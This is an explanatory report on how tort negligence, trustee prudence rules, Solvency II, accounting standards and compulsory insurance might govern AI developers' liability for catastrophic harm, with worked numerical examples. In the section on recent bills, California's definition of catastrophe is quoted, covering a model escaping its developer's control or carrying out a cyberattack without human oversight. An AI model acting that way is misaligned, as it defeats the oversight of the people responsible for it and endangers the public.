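# Can established legal standards of care govern AI developers' liability for catastrophic harm?

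## Two questions: how carefully to act, and how much to set aside

A standard of care is the level of conduct the law requires of someone, and courts use it to judge whether that person was at fault. Drivers, surgeons and factory owners must all meet one. So must frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because tort law (which covers the civil wrongs for which a victim can sue) applies to new activities by default, without any statute. A separate body of law covers people who hold money that others will one day claim. Trustees must invest prudently, and insurers must keep enough funds to pay their policyholders. Scholars, legislators and AI companies disagree about whether these older standards can govern liability for catastrophic harm, such as a pandemic that began with a model's advice or a cyberattack that shut down a region's hospitals.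 The debate is mostly American, and the details vary by state because each state has its own tort law.

That debate mixes two questions: how carefully a developer must act, and how much money or insurance it must hold to pay the people it injures. A company can do well on one and badly on the other, and a law that settles one may not address the other.

### What a plaintiff must prove

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) finds that ordinary negligence, which covers harm caused by carelessness, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The victim must show that duty, breach, causation and damage are each more likely than not.

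Duty means that the defendant owed care to this victim. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. It does not arise from a contract, and it extends to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. In most lawsuits nobody contests it. But under an old exception that matters a good deal for AI, people generally have no duty to stop a third party from doing harm unless, for example, they have custody of that third party or have themselves increased the danger.

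Breach means falling short of the standard of care. The usual standard is reasonable care, or what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the circumstances, which a jury ordinarily decides. The test is objective. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the law expects the same care of a newly licensed teenager as of a professional racing driver, and by the same logic an unpaid hobbyist who trains models would have to know what the reasonably prudent modeller knows. That would include techniques in common use but probably not last month's research. Following industry practice is not a complete defence, since a whole industry can lag behind acceptable precautions.

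Causation requires both factual and proximate cause. Under the "but for" test, factual cause means that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Proximate cause excludes injuries that are too remote or too unforeseeable. A criminal who misuses a product may break the causal chain between its maker and the victim, but van der Merwe and colleagues report that the modern trend is to excuse the maker only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies would find it hard to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because they have publicly warned of serious misuse of their own models. Courts have still shielded some manufacturers, such as gun makers, from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable. Choi gives little weight to a different defence, that the model itself was an independent actor whose behaviour nobody could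 predict. A developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible if the general nature of the harm was foreseeable.

Damage, finally, means an actual injury of a kind the law recognises. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but no one can sue them for negligence. Bodily injury and property damage count, as do the resulting medical bills and lost wages. Pure economic loss, such as the profits a shop loses when its street closes, usually does not, because judges fear that such claims would have no limit. A minority of courts make exceptions where they can restrict who is able to claim.

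### Liability without carelessness, and duties of loyalty

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. The standard examples are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a populated area. Before adding an activity to this list of "abnormally dangerous" ones, courts consider its risk, how far reasonable care can reduce that risk, its value to society and how common it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts seldom extend the list and typically decline to apply it to dangerous objects that have left the defendant's control. Products liability, the law of defective goods, is strict in some respects and resembles negligence in others. Ramakrishnan observes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product. Some legislators and advocacy groups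 would rather write strict liability for AI into statute.

Fiduciary duty requires someone who manages another person's affairs to act loyally and prudently for that person. A trustee who carefully picks a sound investment, but does so because her brother earns the commission, has breached the duty of loyalty. Some scholars would treat companies that hold large amounts of personal data, including AI developers, as fiduciaries for their users. Choi reports the objection that a company cannot put its users first while also serving its shareholders, and he doubts that a duty of loyalty would change how engineers work. Another difficulty in applying fiduciary duty to catastrophic harm is that most victims would be strangers who had entrusted nothing to the developer. The duty of prudence, which governs how trustees and insurers handle money, may be more useful.

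### Rules and standards

With a rule such as "Do not drive faster than 50," the legislature decides in advance what is required, so a driver can read the limit on a sign and a police officer can check compliance with a radar gun. But 50 is too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty road. A standard such as "Drive reasonably" adapts to both conditions, though the driver may learn only afterwards, from a court, what it required.

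AI statutes already contain both rules and standards. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets rules when it covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The legislature also used the language of a standard when it wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks, though this finding imposes no duty by itself. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes further by defining "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and magnitude of each. The definition contains no numbers, so whoever applies it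 has to find the probabilities elsewhere.

Every standard depends on outside sources in this way. A developer cannot learn from the words "reasonable care" whether to test a model for two weeks or six months. To decide, a court looks to earlier judgments in similar cases, industry custom, expert witnesses, and data on how often accidents happen and what prevents them. If a defendant broke a safety law meant to protect people from the harm that occurred, many courts also treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, so a rule can supply part of a standard's content.

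Courts judging drivers can draw on a century of judgments, familiar habits, a traffic code and data on millions of accidents. They have far less to draw on for frontier AI, and Choi warns that reasonableness works poorly as a test where opinion is deeply divided. He points to software engineering, where long efforts to define reasonable practice have produced rival camps and little evidence that any one approach is safer. Doctors and lawyers also disagree among themselves, and courts accept conduct that follows an established school of thought, even a minority one. That solution requires established schools, and it is disputed whether AI development has any settled custom.

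The distinction between rules and standards also applies to how much money to set aside. A requirement to carry $100 million of insurance is a rule, while a requirement to hold "adequate" funds is a standard. What counts as adequate depends mostly on records of past losses.

### Care and the ability to pay

A standard of financial provision sets how much money or insurance a party must hold against claims. It can take several forms. A reserve is money set aside to meet expected or possible claims. A capital requirement makes a firm hold enough of its own funds to absorb losses larger than it expected. Insurance transfers the risk to another company for a premium, normally up to a stated limit. Under a financial responsibility requirement, a firm must prove, through insurance, a bond or its own assets, that it can pay for harm it may cause. Most American states, for example, require motorists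 both to drive carefully and to carry liability insurance, and driving carefully does not exempt them from the insurance requirement.

Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to write code that disables a regional power grid. The power stays off for weeks, and the losses come to $200 billion.

In the first case, the developer was careful. It tested the model for exactly this kind of misuse, hired outside experts to try to defeat its safeguards, and watched for suspicious accounts. The attacker got through with a trick that no one in the field had seen. A jury could well find that the developer took reasonable care. But its assets and insurance total only $20 billion, a tenth of the loss. It would then have acted carefully enough but set aside too little, by any standard based on the size of the disaster. How much the victims can collect depends on the liability rule. In negligence, a careful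 developer owes them nothing, so they bear the whole loss however much money it has. Under strict liability, it owes them everything the law lets them recover, but if that were the full $200 billion, they would collect at most a tenth of it.

In the reverse case, the developer skipped the tests to meet a launch date but has $300 billion that it could use to pay claims. Skipping the tests was careless, and the developer's ability to pay the victims has no bearing on whether it was at fault.

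Both questions matter when a careless developer can't pay for all the harm it causes. If a company with $20 billion causes $200 billion in damage, the victims can win in court and still collect only a tenth of what they lost. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The company also has less incentive to take care, because it loses the same $20 billion whether the damage is $20 billion or $200 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot give a company a sufficient financial reason to avoid harms larger than its capitalisation. An essay in the magazine Noema argues that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

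The $200 billion is an estimate of losses, and the developer's legal liability could be smaller. A blackout damages transformers, spoils food and kills patients who depend on machines, and a court can award damages for all of that. But much of the cost would fall on businesses that suffered no physical damage and could not trade. In most states those businesses would recover little or nothing in negligence, even from a developer that had been grossly careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability they regard as "enormous" or "indeterminate". Anyone who sets a financial requirement therefore has to decide whether it should cover all the harm from an accident or only the part for which a court would hold the developer liable. In the grid case, the two figures could differ by many billions of dollars.

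### How recent bills define a catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. California's definition covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York replaced an earlier term with the same definition. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois adopted a virtually identical definition in SB 315.

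Two other measures deal directly with liability. A second Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit when victims can sue; Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) gives the bill's definition of "critical harms". The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures written by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would instead impose strict liability.

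| Measure | Status | People | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident of a listed kind |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Effective 1 January 2027 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident of a listed kind |
| Illinois SB 315 | Effective 1 January 2027 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Virtually identical to California and New York |
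| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, text of July 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | List includes help with a "cyber weapon" |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bill, reported April 2026 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Or use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Model bill, July 2026 | 100 deaths, or 500 substantial injuries | More than $1 billion within 12 months | Or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |

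The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed an earlier version of SB 53 that had a different threshold, more than 100 people, and counted damage to "rights in money or property", where the final law refers only to property. The earlier wording might have covered more of the purely financial losses from a blackout.

The grid case could fall outside California's definition altogether, even though at $200 billion it seems to clear every threshold easily. The listed incidents are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A human attacker who only gets a model's help with hostile code does not clearly fit any of these. The federal bill covers the case through its reference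 to cyber weapons, at least if the help was not publicly available, and the model bill covers it through critical infrastructure.

California, New York and Illinois use the definition to decide what developers must assess, publish and report, so meeting it would not make a developer pay. New York's law creates no right for victims to sue over a violation, and it leaves every duty under other law in place, including the duty of reasonable care.

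### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on an AI developer's liability for harm on this scale. Current cases involve far fewer victims, and few have got beyond preliminary questions. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over consumer harm and wrongful death (Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). Thirty of them were new and concerned the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where an attacker who had used ChatGPT killed eight people and injured 27. Even that toll is below the lowest threshold in the table. The latest decision in the Tumbler Ridge suits concerned which chat records the public may see from 8 December 2026 and did not address who is liable (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, 2026).

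OpenAI's defences closely follow the elements of negligence. On duty, it argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's obligation to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats (Field 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). In separate suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it contends that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On 25 November, it was again asking the court to dismiss the Florida claims (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A developer in the grid case would very likely raise the same points.

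An authoritative answer may not come soon, either. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first major tort suits over a chatbot. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle it and four related cases before any court had decided whether they had taken reasonable care. Most viable tort claims end in settlement, and settlements create no precedent.

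## Prudence and solvency standards in finance

Over about 300 years of judging people who handle other people's money, courts have developed a prudence standard. It requires a trustee, pension manager or insurer to act with the care and skill of a prudent person in that role. It works much like reasonable care, because a trustee who chose investments prudently does not have to make up the loss if they fail. The standard therefore can't guarantee that the money will be there when someone claims it. Solvency rules are meant to come closer to that guarantee by setting how much an insurer must hold.

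### The prudent man rule

In a trust, one person hands property to another, the trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries. Early English courts tried to keep trustees careful by limiting what they could buy. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2017), in *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk*, trace this practice to 1720, when shares in the South Sea Company collapsed after a speculative boom. The Court of Chancery then settled on a list of investments it would presume proper, and statutes in England and the United States later adopted similar lists. These lists favoured government bonds and first mortgages and tended to leave out company shares. Trustees could easily tell what the law allowed, but they risked liability if they bought a sound investment that was not on the list.

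The highest court in Massachusetts rejected this approach in 1830. John McLean had left $50,000 in trust to support his widow, and whatever remained at her death was to go to Harvard College and the Massachusetts General Hospital. The trustees, Jonathan and Francis Amory, put the money into manufacturing and insurance shares. When the shares fell, Harvard and the hospital demanded that Francis Amory, the surviving trustee, make up the loss. They argued that shares in trading companies put the capital at risk and that he should have chosen safer investments.

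In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory* (1830), Justice Samuel Putnam reviewed supposedly safe investments and found risk in all of them. The government's credit had been poor at the end of the last war, and a creditor could not sue the government as he could sue a company. Banks lend to merchants who can go bankrupt. Land fluctuates in value, and its title can prove bad. "Do what you will," Putnam wrote, "the capital is at hazard." Since no trustee could avoid risk, the court asked only how the trustee had dealt with it. A trustee must act faithfully and "observe how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs" when investing for the long term rather than speculating, considering both the probable income and the probable safety of the capital.

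Putnam applied this test to what the trustees knew when they acted. McLean was a shrewd investor who had put nearly half his own property into manufacturing shares within the previous few years. Shares in one of the companies the trustees chose, the Merrimack Manufacturing Company, rose by 20% between February 1824 and December 1825. Their later fall did not make the choice imprudent. Putnam reasoned that no prudent person would agree to be a trustee if trustees had to pay for every such loss.

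The test still barred trustees from betting the fund on lotteries, even if McLean himself had been a lucky gambler. It also barred them from buying shares in a company that paid high dividends but whose charter would expire around the time the widow was likely to die, because Harvard and the hospital would then have received nothing.

McLean's will had left the investments to the Amorys' judgment, so Putnam would have held them liable only for gross neglect or wilful mismanagement, which is much harder to prove than a lack of prudence. A probate court had also approved their choice of shares years earlier, and nobody had appealed. The result therefore did not depend on the passage about prudent men that made the case famous.

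### From the prudent man to the prudent investor

Begleiter, in *Does the Prudent Investor Need the Uniform Prudent Investor Act*, finds that the fundamentals of the rule changed little between 1830 and 1990. The rule spread slowly, and many states kept their lists of approved investments until the mid-twentieth century, when they began to follow a model statute that the American Bankers Association had sponsored in 1942. The commentary in the Maine Legislature's *LD 1618*, a later trust investment bill, describes that statute as an attempt to codify the language of Amory.

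Meanwhile, courts had been turning the standard back into a set of rules. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff describe how judges generalised from the facts of earlier cases until whole categories of investment counted as "speculative", and therefore imprudent whatever the circumstances. In 1959 the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the law, said that a trustee should presumptively not buy shares in a company without regular earnings and dividends, or buy any securities with borrowed money. Courts also judged each investment in isolation. A trustee with twenty holdings could be liable for the one that failed even if the portfolio had done well, which made it risky to diversify. Many trustees retreated into government bonds, and the trusts lost value to inflation.

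Judges also sometimes expected trustees to know more than they could have known. In *In re Chamberlain's Estate*, a New Jersey case from 1931, a man had died in August 1929 owning shares, shortly before the stock market crash. The court held that his executors should have sold the shares at once because everyone knew that a crash "was almost sure to occur", and it counted the loss against their pay. But if everyone had known this, share prices would not have been so high. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff treat the case as an infamous example of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was.

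The Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994), a model statute for the states, responded to both problems. It requires "reasonable care, skill, and caution", in the words of Georgia's version on the legal database Counsel Stack. Courts must assess each asset as part of the whole portfolio, and the trustee needs an overall strategy whose risks and expected returns suit the trust. A volatile share that would be reckless as a widow's only investment may be sensible as one of a hundred. The trustee must also diversify unless special circumstances make it better not to. The Texas Property Code's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2003) requires courts to judge trustees by the facts and circumstances when they decided or acted, "and not by hindsight".

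The trustee owes these duties to the beneficiaries. Texas's version of the Act requires a trustee to invest solely in their interest and to act impartially if their interests differ, as those of McLean's widow and Harvard did. Beneficiaries enforce the duties themselves by suing the trustee, who may have to repay the trust's losses from a breach. The person who sets up the trust can loosen or tighten most of the Act's requirements in the trust document.

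The requirement to diversify comes from a distinction in financial economics between two kinds of risk. Idiosyncratic risk affects a single company, such as a fire at its factory, and a trustee who holds shares in a hundred companies will barely notice the loss. Market risk, such as a recession, affects nearly all companies at once, so owning more of them does not help much, but investors can expect a higher return for bearing it. The Act requires trustees to eliminate idiosyncratic risk where they can and to take on as much market risk as the trust can tolerate.

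Every state has now adopted the prudent investor rule by statute. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff compared banks' trust holdings before and after the change. Banks moved money from government bonds into shares, but those with the smallest average accounts did not, which is desirable because small trusts are less able to withstand a fall in the market. Banks also appear to have adjusted their portfolios more often to keep risk near its target. These results count against critics who, after the 2008 financial crisis, blamed the rule for excessive shareholdings and called for a return to lists or safe harbours.

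But Schanzenbach and Sitkoff do not claim that trustees ended up with the right amount of risk. Experts disagree about how to measure market risk and how much of it a given trust should bear, and under the official restatement of the law, no fixed degree of risk is prudent or imprudent. Trustees can consult a long record of market prices and nearly two centuries of cases, but the prudence standard still does not specify how much risk to take.

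### Pension managers under ERISA

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) sets a stricter version of the standard for the people who manage most private pension plans in the United States. Section 404(a)(1)(B), which appears in govinfo's *Title 29—Labor § 1104*, requires the care, skill, prudence and diligence of "a prudent man acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters". Lawyers often call this the "prudent expert" standard because it compares the manager with someone who knows how to run a pension plan, rather than with sensible people looking after their own money, as in Amory. A well-meaning executive who runs the company's plan in his spare time can breach it by missing a problem that a competent pension manager would have caught.

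Plan managers must act solely in the interest of the plan's participants and their beneficiaries, and only to provide benefits and cover reasonable expenses. They must also diversify to reduce the risk of large losses, unless it is clearly prudent not to. Participants and the Department of Labor can sue. According to PolicyRisk, a reference site, a manager who breaches these duties is personally liable for the plan's resulting losses and must give up any profit from misusing its assets.

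As in trust law, a bad result does not prove a breach. *Interpreting Prudence and Loyalty Under ERISA*, from the trade publication PLANSPONSOR, explains that managers need not find the cheapest option or the best-performing fund. They risk claims if they never look at competing bids or if they keep a fund that has trailed similar funds for years, because both suggest inattention. In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), the Supreme Court held that managers must keep monitoring a plan's investments and remove imprudent ones, and that participants' freedom to choose among the options does not excuse a manager for offering bad ones.

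Congress focused most heavily on process in a safe harbour it added in 2019 for plan managers selecting an insurer to pay retirees a guaranteed income. A manager meets the prudence requirement by searching objectively and thoroughly, considering each insurer's finances and costs, and concluding that the chosen insurer can pay and that its price is reasonable. To assess the insurer's finances, the manager can generally rely on the insurer's written statements. The insurer must confirm, among other things, that it has a licence, has filed audited accounts and has met state reserve requirements for the past seven years, and that a state official examines its finances at least every five years.

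If the insurer later fails and the retirees lose their income, the manager who followed these steps is not liable. Whether the retirees get paid then depends on how much money the insurer was required to hold.

### Two duties under Solvency II

The main European law on that question is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), known as Solvency II. It covers insurers and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, and supervisors in each member state enforce it. Its main aim is to protect policyholders and beneficiaries (anyone with a right under an insurance contract). Insurers, like trustees and pension managers, therefore owe these duties to people who already have a claim on the money. Whether similar duties could protect strangers is disputed. American insurers answer to state regulators, who have their own capital formulas.

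Article 132 of the Directive, as given in *Prudent person principle* by the European Union's insurance and pensions authority (EIOPA), sets a "prudent person" standard for how insurers invest. They may buy only assets whose risks they can properly identify, measure, monitor, manage, control and report. They must look after the security, quality, liquidity and profitability of the portfolio as a whole. Assets that back promises to policyholders must suit the nature and length of those promises, so an insurer that will owe pensions in 30 years should invest differently from one that expects storm claims next winter. If an insurer's interests conflict with those of its policyholders and beneficiaries, it must put theirs first.

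The principle closely resembles the prudent investor rule, since both focus on the whole portfolio and reject lists of permitted investments. Member states may not require insurers to buy particular categories of assets. Supervisors supply much of the detail through guidance, as courts do for trustees through their judgments. The PRA, Britain's insurance regulator, has published a long statement of what it expects under the principle. It deals particularly with assets that do not trade on a regulated market and so have no ready price.

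Article 132 applies to the assets an insurer buys. It does not restrict the policies the insurer sells or set a minimum for its total assets. An insurer could invest all its money prudently and still have too little to pay its claims.

The Directive divides the amount an insurer must hold into two layers. The first is its "technical provisions", the reserve for claims it expects. Their value is roughly what another insurer would charge to take over all its obligations, and the insurer must calculate it from current, credible information and realistic assumptions. The second layer, the Solvency Capital Requirement, is held on top of the first to cover losses larger than expected.

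The Directive's preamble says this capital should give policyholders "reasonable assurance" that the insurer will pay on time. That phrase is as vague as "prudence" or "reasonable care", but Article 101 sets a numerical standard. It requires an insurer to hold enough capital to absorb its losses over the next year with a probability of 99.5%, so that it would be ruined no more than once in 200 cases. This measure is called value-at-risk. Bank capital rules also use probability thresholds, and some proposals for AI developers borrow from them.

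The 99.5% level is a policy choice made by legislators. Meeting it does not guarantee that an insurer will last 200 years. An insurer that held exactly the required capital at the start of every year, with each year's result independent of the others, would have about an 18% chance of ruin at some point in 40 years (1 − 0.995^40).

Insurers must take into account "all quantifiable risks", including policy claims, market falls, borrower defaults and operational failures. Most calculate the capital they need with a standard formula, though supervisors can approve an insurer's own model. According to the Directive's preamble, some risks can be properly addressed only through good governance, not a capital requirement. This is one reason insurers must also have risk management, compliance, internal audit and actuarial staff.

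A supervisor can act before an insurer fails to pay a claim. Insurers calculate their capital requirement at least once a year and monitor it continuously. If an insurer's capital drops below the requirement, the supervisor intervenes, and does so more forcefully as the capital approaches a lower floor called the Minimum Capital Requirement. That floor corresponds to a probability of about 85% that the insurer stays solvent over the next year, and it must lie between 25% and 45% of the full requirement. An insurer that falls below the floor and cannot recover quickly loses its authorisation. A trust beneficiary, by contrast, usually discovers imprudence after the money is gone and then has to prove it in court.

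### A calculation with 10,000 policies

Suppose an insurer has sold 10,000 policies. Each has a 1% chance of producing a claim this year, every claim is for $10,000, and one customer's claim makes no other claim more or less likely. (Solvency II exempts some insurers with premium income below €5 million, which this one would be, but the arithmetic works in the same way for larger companies.)

The insurer should expect 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 claims, which would cost $1 million. The actual number will vary from year to year, and for independent policies the standard deviation, a measure of the usual variation, is

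√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 9.95 claims.

With this many policies, the number of claims closely follows a bell curve, and 99.5% of a bell curve lies below 2.576 standard deviations above the average, which here is about 25.6 extra claims. The insurer can therefore be 99.5% confident of facing no more than about 126 claims, or $1.26 million. If it ignores interest, expenses and other risks, it needs a reserve of about $1 million for the claims it expects, or $100 per policy, and about $260,000 of capital for any claims beyond that, or $26 per policy.

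In this example, the probability the legislators choose has little effect on the total. The total would be about $1.23 million at 99% and about $1.31 million at 99.9%. A supervisor who thought 99.5% too lenient could demand far greater safety for another $5 per policy.

The calculation is easy and precise because the policies are independent. In a large group, some customers' good luck offsets most of the bad luck of others, just as a fire at one factory barely affects a diversified trust. This works better with more policies. An insurer with only 100 of these policies would expect one claim but would need enough money for four, or four times the expected cost, to have 99.5% confidence of covering its claims. With a million policies, it would need only about 2.6% more than the expected cost.

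Now suppose the claims are not independent. All 10,000 customers use the same software, and each year there is a 1% chance that a single flaw will cause a claim on every policy. The expected annual cost is still $1 million (1% of $100 million), but customers who don't claim no longer offset those who do. In 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it pays $100 million. Since a 1% chance is greater than 1 in 200, the insurer has to be able to pay the full $100 million.

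The result is even stranger for a rarer, larger event. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, the property-damage threshold in several of the AI bills, again has an expected cost of $1 million.

| What the insurer covers | Expected cost in a year | Total at the 99.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 claim | $1 million | About $1.26 million |
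| The same 10,000 policies, with a 1% chance that all produce a claim together | $1 million | $100 million |
| A single event with a 0.1% chance of a $1 billion loss | $1 million | $0 |

The last figure is zero because nothing happens in 999 years out of 1,000, so an insurer with no money would still survive more than 99.5% of the time. Value-at-risk doesn't measure how bad the remaining years are, so the figure would still be zero if the loss were $1 trillion. In practice an insurer would need a reserve for the expected cost and capital for its many other risks, so its total requirement would not be zero. But a capital rule based on 1 year in 200 may require little or nothing against a rarer disaster, however large. Anyone applying such a rule to catastrophic harm would have to choose a higher probability of survival or use a different measure, such as the average loss in the worst years.

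The insurer also has to know that the chance of a claim is 1%. If it is really 2%, the average year brings 200 claims, and the $1.26 million will almost certainly run out. But with 10,000 independent policies, a true rate of 1% would produce between about 80 and 120 claims in 95 years out of 100, so a single year with 200 claims would show that the estimate was wrong. The insurer could then raise its premiums before it had lost very much. The same calculation is much harder for a harm with no past claims on which to base the rate.

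### When a company can record a loss

Frontier developers are not insurers, so rules such as Solvency II do not apply to them. Like other American companies that follow the usual accounting rules, they are subject to ASC 450, the Financial Accounting Standards Board's rules on contingencies. A loss contingency is an existing situation, such as a pending lawsuit, that may turn out to have cost the company money. ASC 450 requires a company to report its finances properly to investors and other readers of its accounts. Auditors check compliance, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can take action against a listed company that fails to comply.

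A company must charge a loss against its profits if it is probable that, by the date of the accounts, the company had incurred a liability or an asset had lost value, and if it can reasonably estimate the amount. "Probable" here means that the event that will confirm the loss is likely to happen. If a loss is only reasonably possible, or is probable but impossible to estimate, the company describes it in a note to the accounts instead of charging it. If the company can estimate only a range, and no figure in the range is a better estimate than any other, it records the lowest.

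The word "already" rules out charges for future accidents, even when a company can predict their total cost. A company might have 10,000 uninsured delivery vans, each with a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 accident next year. It could predict next year's cost as well as the insurer in the earlier example could, but it couldn't charge the expected $1 million against this year's profits, because the accidents haven't happened yet. The rule goes back to a standard that the board issued in 1975, which also stopped insurers from recording liabilities for future hurricanes. If companies could charge for losses that might happen, they could make good years look worse and bad years look better.

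A harm that has never happened fails the first condition and usually the second. Suppose a frontier developer's staff believed that the $200 billion blackout described earlier had a 1% chance of happening next year, and that the company would be liable for all of it. The expected cost would be $2 billion, but the company could not record any charge. After a blackout, it would probably just disclose the lawsuits at first. If its lawyers later concluded that it would probably lose between $2 billion and $50 billion, and no amount in that range was a better estimate than any other, it would record $2 billion and disclose that the loss could be higher.

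Under ASC 450, a developer can still prepare for a disaster by keeping extra cash, buying insurance or earmarking part of its shareholders' equity. Insurers, for example, hold capital against future hurricanes even though they can't record them as liabilities. But ordinary accounting will not lead a developer to build up a reserve for a first catastrophe, and its accounts may not show that it needs one. Even recording a charge only lowers the company's reported profit and adds a liability to its balance sheet, and the company can still spend the money on other things. A legislature that wants the money to be there before an accident has to require it separately.

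## Compulsory insurance and security in hazardous industries

Legislators already require reactor owners, offshore oil companies and mine operators to prove in advance that they can pay for certain harms. These financial responsibility requirements give victims a source of money and are also meant to make dangerous businesses more careful. The second purpose is harder to achieve because a company that buys insurance passes its losses to the insurer.

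### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) models people and companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a company has $50 billion of assets and is strictly liable for any harm it causes. Each year it has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and it could halve that chance by spending $1 billion a year. This would reduce the expected harm from $5 billion a year to $2.5 billion, so society would gain more than the precaution costs. But the company can't lose more than its $50 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $0.5 billion a year to $0.25 billion. That saving is less than the $1 billion cost, so the company would not take the precaution.

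Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the general version in a line. If care costs x, the chance of an accident is p(x) and the harm is h, society wants to minimise

x + p(x)h,

while a company with assets y minimises

x + p(x) × min(y, h).

In the example, the precaution lowers society's total cost from $5 billion to $3.5 billion but raises the company's from $0.5 billion to $1.25 billion. A company would need more than $200 billion in assets of its own before the precaution lowered its total cost.

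The ordinary negligence standard has the advantage of making this problem milder. A company that takes reasonable care avoids liability altogether, whereas under strict liability taking care only makes liability less likely. If reasonable care includes the $1 billion precaution, taking it would save the company its whole expected loss of $0.5 billion. That is still less than the precaution costs, but a company with just over $100 billion would take it under negligence.

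Judgment-proof companies also take up activities that they should avoid. If the business in the example earned $2 billion a year, its owners would run it even though it imposed $5 billion of expected harm on others. Shavell's own example was an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Negligence does not solve this problem even for companies that could pay in full, because a company that takes reasonable care is not liable for the harm it still causes.

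### When compulsory insurance makes companies more careful

The company in the example has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover would cost at least $5 billion a year, and nine-tenths of that premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk never buys such a policy, and a company that dislikes risk buys one only if its assets are large enough.

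If the law requires $300 billion of cover and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is $3 billion a year. Halving the risk cuts the premium by $1.5 billion, which is more than the $1 billion the precaution costs, so the company takes the precaution.

Cover can have this effect even if it is smaller than the harm. Because an accident would use up both the policy and the company's own $50 billion, the precaution would be worthwhile for the company with any cover above about $150 billion. But with that much cover, the victims of a $500 billion accident would recover only about $200 billion, so a requirement large enough to make a company careful may still be far too small to compensate the people it injures.

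All of this depends on the insurer being able to observe how careful the company is and adjust the premium to match. If the premium stays at $3 billion whatever the company does, the precaution again saves it only $0.25 billion. If all $500 billion is insured at a fixed premium, the company has nothing left to lose and would skip even the $0.2 billion precaution that halves the risk, which it would have paid for without insurance. Shavell proved that fully insured companies in this position take no care.

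An insurer can easily check whether a power plant has installed a safety device, but it may struggle to tell how well the plant trains its operators. Shavell imagined an electricity company worth $200 million with a compulsory $1 billion policy. If better training would not reduce its premium, the company might train its staff less well than it would if it were uninsured and had its own $200 million at risk.

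A legislature could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of their own assets. This does not weaken a company's reasons to take care, because its own money is at stake, but it excludes some companies that could easily pay their expected losses. In one of Shavell's examples, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but this is so unlikely that its expected losses are about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who had less than that but were willing to pay the $100,000. His 2005 paper finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm. Compulsory insurance works better than an asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care companies take, but it may work worse if they can't. Most of the statutes he examined let companies meet the requirement with a mix of assets and insurance.

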